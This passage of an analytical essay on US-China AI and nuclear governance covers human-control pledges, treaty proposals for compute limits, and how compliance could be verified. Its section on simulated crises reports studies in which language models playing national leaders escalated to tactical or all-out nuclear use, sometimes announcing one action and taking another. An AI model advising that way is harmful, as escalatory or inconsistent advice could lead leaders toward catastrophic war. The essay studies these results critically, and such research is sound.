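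Both governments put their 2024 agreement on nuclear decisions in writing. The broader military understanding of 2026 rests on what Bessent, an American economic official, said on television, and VOA noted that there was no written statement. Leaders often discuss more than they publish, so Bessent didn't necessarily invent the understanding, but Chinese generals have no known text to obey.

### The three-way meeting on nuclear risk

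Later that day, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a little over an hour, the three leaders' first meeting in this format. According to a White House statement quoted in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised talks, without a timetable, on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three countries to communicate in crises. Accounts of their joint declaration, including Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*, mention fuel supplies, UN reform and international courts, but not AI.

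The sentence about nuclear war is not a pledge of human control, and its history is discouraging. The same three countries, with Britain and France, used it in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (January 3, 2022). Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin soon put his nuclear forces on higher alert. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, said of the Shenzhen meeting that "we need more than diplomatic theatre", according to National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*.

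Still, the promised talks could be a good place to discuss human control. They would partly answer Russia's objection at the UN that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject first. China's main objection to arms control is that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before asking China to limit its much smaller arsenal. A pledge to keep launch decisions in human hands would avoid that objection because it would not limit the number of warheads any country has.

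### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models act when playing national leaders. The best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models acted for invented countries and could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

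Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in total. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each player predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

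In 95 percent of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical threshold | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
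| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the accident rule escalated its choice. No model made a concession, even when losing.

The most worrying result involved deadlines. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of its games. A real missile warning leaves only minutes to respond, so a model that seemed restrained in tests without a deadline might give different advice in a real crisis. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

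The headline rate of 95 percent deserves less weight than it might seem to. In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was often the way to win and conceding helped the opponent. The scale also ranked a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would seem to count as crossing the tactical threshold. And 21 games are too few to estimate rates very precisely.

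In a larger study from August 2026, Jensen and colleagues from the research institute CSIS and Scale AI found much lower rates with a different method. They put multiple-choice questions to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In half of the 151 scenarios, the models had to choose how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of the answers to these scenarios recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and most of those recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, at 1.9 percent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

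The results of the two studies are closer than they appear, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together had about 31 chances per game to use a nuclear weapon. If each chance carried a 2 percent risk, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. Real crises also involve many decisions, so a low rate per answer isn't necessarily reassuring.

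Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a new order each time. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. This is a demanding test, since a model that gives its preferred answer 85 percent of the time will give it all five times only about 44 percent of the time. But an officer who consults such a model once cannot know whether asking again would produce different advice. The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea.

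These experiments are weak evidence about real command systems. Armed forces would presumably modify a commercial model before using it, and much of the AI in early warning is likely to analyze sensor data, which none of the experiments tested. The experiments also did not include military officers. To learn whether human control works, researchers would need to give trained officers a model's advice, some of it wrong, and see how often they rejected it.

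### Whether the pledges matter

Skeptics can reasonably object that the pledges require little sacrifice. No leader wants to lose the power to decide on nuclear war, so most have promised only what they intended to do anyway. Outsiders also cannot check whether states keep the promise. A command system's software is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and even full access would not be enough for an inspector because, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make a catastrophically escalatory decision.

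However, a promise needs less verification than most if each side has its own reasons to keep it. Those reasons weaken when a government fears that an enemy could kill its leaders or find its hidden missiles, since automatic retaliation would then look more attractive. A pledge may therefore be harder to keep when it is needed more. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that governments may also be tempted to automate because automated systems leave humans less chance to back down, which can make a nuclear threat more believable.

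Supporters hope the pledges will establish a norm and give military officers a subject they can discuss. The record offers only slight support for this hope. The 2024 statement did not revive the stalled nuclear talks between Washington and Beijing. But two years later, a president who rejects most of Biden's AI policy apparently accepted a version of the same principle and extended it to other military action. Some lawmakers also want to write the principle into American law. In June 2026, according to Frudd, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in American military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

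The most serious objection, it seems to me, is that the pledges leave out the riskier uses of AI, because a leader is much more likely to rely on a bad warning than to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Conventional weapons pose a similar problem. Frudd also reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. If autonomous drones destroyed a single early-warning radar, the country that sent them might not consider that a major action, but the other side could take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

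### Definitions, exercises and exchanges

The most useful improvement would be a list of decisions that only a named official may take. It should include using nuclear weapons, raising the alert level of nuclear forces, attacking another country's warning or command systems, and delegating any of these powers in advance. Governments could agree on such a list without revealing how their systems work, and the list would also settle much of what "major" means.

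They would also need to define human control. A workable test might require that the official can see evidence from at least two independent sensors, that he has the authority and enough time to refuse, and that nothing happens if he doesn't answer. The president's decision in the warning scenario would fail this test because one program had merged the sensor data, leaving him no separate evidence. States that plan to launch their missiles before incoming ones arrive would face an awkward choice between that plan and human control, since eight minutes may never be enough time to meet the test.

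Exercises could show whether officers use their authority. Each country could feed false alarms into its own warning drills and record how many the officers reject when they see the raw data and how many they reject when they see only an AI summary. Officers who know they are in a drill may reject alarms more readily than they would in a crisis, so the difference between the two rates would be more informative than either rate alone. The countries could then compare methods and perhaps results, although outsiders could not confirm the results.

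American and Chinese officers could also work through fictional cases together, such as an AI program that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Such an exercise requires no secret software, and it would show whether the two sides mean the same thing when they say a human is "involved". Russia could take part through the risk talks promised in Shenzhen, if those talks begin.

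## Limits on AI development and how compliance could be checked

Limits on AI development are easier to check than pledges of human control. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Rivals can count chips and find large buildings, whereas they have no way to see how a general will treat a computer's advice. However, governments would have to give up much more to accept limits on development.

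### What an agreement could limit

The simplest limit is a ceiling on training compute, the number of operations used to train a single model. If both sides kept to it, neither would need to fear that the other was about to produce a far stronger model, and this would remove one reason for a preventive attack. The ceiling applies to compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, although limiting abilities directly would make more sense.

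A limit on chip stocks would also restrict how many copies of a finished model a country could run, and how fast it could expand AI development if the agreement ended. But it would do more harm to civilian users, because hospitals and banks use the same chips as armies. This problem is common in arms control. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to restrict military uses of a technology without losing valuable civilian ones.

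Limits on automated AI research would most directly address the fear of rapid self-improvement. Governments could make developers wait for a fixed period before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic now does this voluntarily for 14 days. The wait would give rivals time to respond. But automated research takes place on a developer's own computers and looks much like ordinary programming, so outsiders would struggle to check compliance.

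Governments could also ban particular uses, such as designing biological weapons or attacking another country's missile warning network. They would give up little by agreeing to these bans, but the bans would also provide the least reassurance, because the same model can do both permitted and forbidden work.

### A strict draft and a lighter alternative

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last decades.

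The MIRI draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about three times that many. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show its code and data to a new technical agency and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, because 50 to 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them.

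Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Owners would keep their property, and large data centers could stay where they are. Operators could keep running existing models, but they would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The draft also puts chip factories under supervision and restricts research that would make AI much more capable or cheaper to train.

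A government that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days. A council, initially just the United States and China, could then order an inspection, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

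This procedure might work against a small country, but it has a serious weakness in disputes between the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had used force without good reason. Both would then rely on their own intelligence and their own judgment about when to attack, which is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It seems unlikely that either government would accept a foreign strike on its data centers just because it had signed a clause allowing one.

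Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to such a treaty. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits as political support grew. Governments could also register the largest data centers first, declaring those with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Intelligence agencies could then check the largest sites first, but a dishonest government would have more time to conceal the rest.

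A lighter agreement could rely on notification and testing. Each government would tell the other before one of its developers began a training run above 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale that China's draft standards single out. National institutes would then test the finished model for dangers that both countries recognize, such as help with biological weapons, and exchange summaries of the results. Bessent already expects the two sides to compare testing methods. The notices have a precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Russia continued to give these notices after it suspended New START.

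Notification would need no foreign inspectors and could begin within months. It would also create a record of declared training runs that inspectors could use later if the governments agreed on limits. But it would not prevent any training run, and news of a rival's very large run might lead a government to hurry its own developers. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is near would find notification more proportionate than limits, while those who share MIRI's fears would consider it far too weak.

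### Layers of verification

No single method could show that a state was following a limit on AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the main methods into mechanisms on chips, devices elsewhere in a data center, and information from people. Chip records and outside observation would support all three.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
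| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now for new chips; poor for older stocks in China | Companies' customers and sales |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centers are and roughly how big | In use now | Little that rivals cannot already see |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Possible now if governments agree | Building layout, security and customers |
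| Power and network sensors; repeating samples of declared work | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Needs more development | Patterns of use, and perhaps code or data |
| Hardware guarantees | Whether a chip has followed agreed rules | Two to five years for secure versions | Only compliance, if the design is sound |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans and undeclared projects | Possible now, but unreliable | Whatever the person knows |

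Sales records work well for tracking new chips because few companies make them, but they are much less useful for chips already in China. The low and high ends of the plausible range for smuggled chips alone differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. If China declared its stock, American officials could not tell from sales records whether the list was complete.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 10,000 H100s uses roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. Their 16-chip rule would therefore depend mainly on each government policing its own territory honestly.

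Sensors inside a data center can show whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions, which satellites cannot show. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data with one another during training. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work an operator had declared and check whether the results match.

Hardware guarantees might eventually make many of these visits unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a second, "guarantee" processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would confirm to outsiders that the chip had followed certain rules, such as not taking part in a training run above the ceiling. Ideally, the other country would learn nothing about the model or its data.

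Both countries would have to trust the design, which would be difficult. Aarne and Petrie note that existing security features protect against commercial threats, and that chip companies often compromise on security testing to release products sooner. China would also have reason to suspect an American design, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened encryption standards. The two countries could develop a new processor together and make each engineer justify every choice. Or each could supply its own processor, and the chip would stop working if the two disagreed. Including both processors might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

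Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they examined a random 0.1 percent of finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000.

Scher and colleagues took their two-to-five-year estimate from a 2024 study because they knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions might be ready within months. After that, manufacturers would still have to produce enough new chips or modify the old ones, so an agreement signed in 2027 would need human inspectors for its first few years.

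Informants can report things that no sensor detects. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers by MIRI's estimate, so a large secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. The draft treaty offers asylum to informants and their families, but a Chinese engineer who reported a state project would still take a much greater risk than an American one, so the United States would probably benefit less from informants than China would.

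Weak methods can be useful in combination. If each of three methods had a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret project, and they failed independently, the project would have only a 12.5 percent chance of escaping all three. In practice, a government that could hide its project from one method would probably be better than average at hiding it from the others, which would make the chance of escape higher.

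### The conflict between checking and secrecy

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both could save a great deal of money by doing so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries refuse because inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, doesn't account for why countries don't remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere. An agreement needs enough checking to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by attacking or building up its own forces.

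A simplified version of their model shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons program costs 2 and has a 20 percent chance of success. Success would be worth 60 more to the cheat than getting caught and punished, so the program's expected value is 0.2 × 60 − 2, or 10. The agreement is worth 20 to the cheat, so cheating is unattractive only if it would end the agreement at least half the time. Success would end it in 20 percent of cases, because the new weapon would not stay secret. The other side must therefore detect the program in at least 30 of the remaining 80 percent of cases, a detection rate of 37.5 percent.

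If spies and satellites can detect at least 37.5 percent of programs, the two countries need no inspections. If not, inspections have to make up the difference. Suppose that inspections good enough to detect more than 30 percent of programs would expose so many of the inspected country's weaknesses that the inspecting country would prefer to attack. Then no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If the danger began only at 50 percent, any detection rate between 37.5 and 50 percent would be acceptable to both.

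Iraq is the clearest case in the study. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

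American and Soviet negotiators found a way around the problem for intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet plant, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Hardware guarantees apply the same idea to chips.

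Verification conflicts with secrecy more for AI than for missiles in one respect, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Inspectors with access to the weights might spread the capability that the treaty was meant to contain. Military data centers would be even more sensitive. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access there, which would protect secrets but leave the rival least certain about the sites it worries about most.

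Coe and Vaynman expect that a neutral inspector, better sensors that work from outside, and more open societies would ease the conflict. China's secrecy makes greater openness less likely. A neutral agency could help if it reported only whether a state had complied, but after the inspections in Iraq, governments have good reason to worry that an inspection team might include spies.

### How much time a limit buys

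Breakout is a fast move from compliance to a prohibited capability, before others can detect it and respond. Suppose the prohibited capability is a dangerous model that would take 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or about 400 trillion when running at 40 percent of that speed. At the lower rate, ten thousand chips would finish the training run in about 289 days, and a hundred thousand would finish it in about 29.

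If the other side takes 60 days to detect the run, confirm what it is and respond, it has plenty of time in the first case and is a month too late in the second. To finish within 60 days, the run would need about 48,000 chips. Agencies can probably find a data center with 10,000, so keeping a run of this size secret looks difficult, at least at first. Real projects also need time for preparation, failed attempts and further training, so these figures are close to the minimum.

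A country could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's stock, China has around two million H100 equivalents, and the United States has several times more. One million chips working together could finish the run in three days, though this would be very hard to arrange today. Monitoring alone would give almost no protection against such a breakout, so the parties would have to slow the declared chips, for instance by restricting the connections among them, or keep many switched off.

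Better algorithms shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 3 days |
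| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 1 day |

After about 17 months, even the smaller cluster could finish within 60 days. After just over four years, a legal run at the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would produce what once took 10²⁶ operations. Governments could lower the ceiling each year to compensate, but the lower limit would soon affect small companies and eventually people with ordinary computers.

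The MIRI draft therefore restricts the research itself. If this slowed the improvement from a factor of three a year to a factor of one and a half, it would take almost four years before the cluster of 10,000 chips could finish within 60 days. But research needs far less equipment than training, so it is much harder to monitor. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. A research ban would also raise serious questions about free speech, and Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

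Their draft also focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. If models can now do a growing share of that work, as Amodei warned, inspectors would also have to monitor what finished models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

### Two treaties without inspections

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships and agreed to scrap dozens of them. They relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. This worked reasonably well because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals had time to respond. As Coe and Vaynman explain, the same powers could not agree on limits on aircraft, partly because a factory could switch from civilian to military planes and nobody could easily see the difference.

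The treaty held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, but it did not resolve the rivalry behind the arms race. The powers still competed in other weapons, including cruisers until a second treaty limited those in 1930. Japan, which had accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, one of the two heaviest battleships in history.

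The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create it and then secretly expanded its own program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspected a program for years but learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

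Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The ban has still had some value, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, but it did little to reassure anyone about the Soviet Union.

Rivals can find a large data center, but they cannot easily see whether its work is permitted. AI research is harder to find because, as in biology, a small team in an ordinary building can do important work. Limits on the largest training sites therefore seem more likely to stabilize relations than limits on research or use. Even these would be harder to check than limits on battleships, because a battleship took years to build, while a training run may take a month, which leaves less time to detect a violation.

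### How limits could make things worse

A weaker state may reject a limit that preserves its rival's advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that concludes the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Japan's resentment of its naval quota is another example of a weaker state objecting to such a limit.

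A ceiling on each training run would avoid the unfairness of a freeze on total compute, but the United States would still have more chips, so it could break out of the agreement faster. The parties could reduce that difference by switching off a larger share of American chips or moving some to a third country, though Congress would probably object to either.

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so they have no interest in a stability that preserves it. This is a good reason to doubt agreements that depend on goodwill. But the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted very different international orders, and they still agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several aims at once, including disarmament,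 stability and advantage, so the parties did not have to want the same thing from them.

Inspections could also create false confidence. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret project, and inspectors would find such a project 60 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. Leaders who treated a clean report as proof that no project exists might cut their own intelligence work or dismiss a later warning. The MIRI draft partly guards against this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Inspectors could also publish how large a project they would probably miss.

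MIRI's register would list the location and number of chips at every declared site, which could reassure a rival but also help it choose targets. Moving smaller groups of chips into fewer buildings would also make them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because a country whose chips are easy to disable has less to gain from breaking out of the agreement. In a crisis, however, each side might want to disable the other's chips first. For the largest data centers, the register would add little to what satellites and company announcements already show. Details of security, power connections and military work are more dangerous, but inspectors do not need to pass these on to their governments.

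Finally, an agreement that limited training but let chips accumulate could lead to a rush to train more powerful models when it ended. If the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow more than sixfold in two years, and the United States and China could both use the larger stock as soon as the limits ended. The MIRI draft would require a departing country to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chips, which neither country would be likely to do. Scher and colleagues also suggest switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but a government might fear that its rival would use the switches during a war.

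A cap on chip production seems safer because both countries would have fewer chips with which to race if the treaty ended, although it would cost chipmakers and their customers money every year. Governments could also agree in advance to raise the training limit in small steps after the treaty ended, so that there would be no single day when each country had a reason to start before the other.
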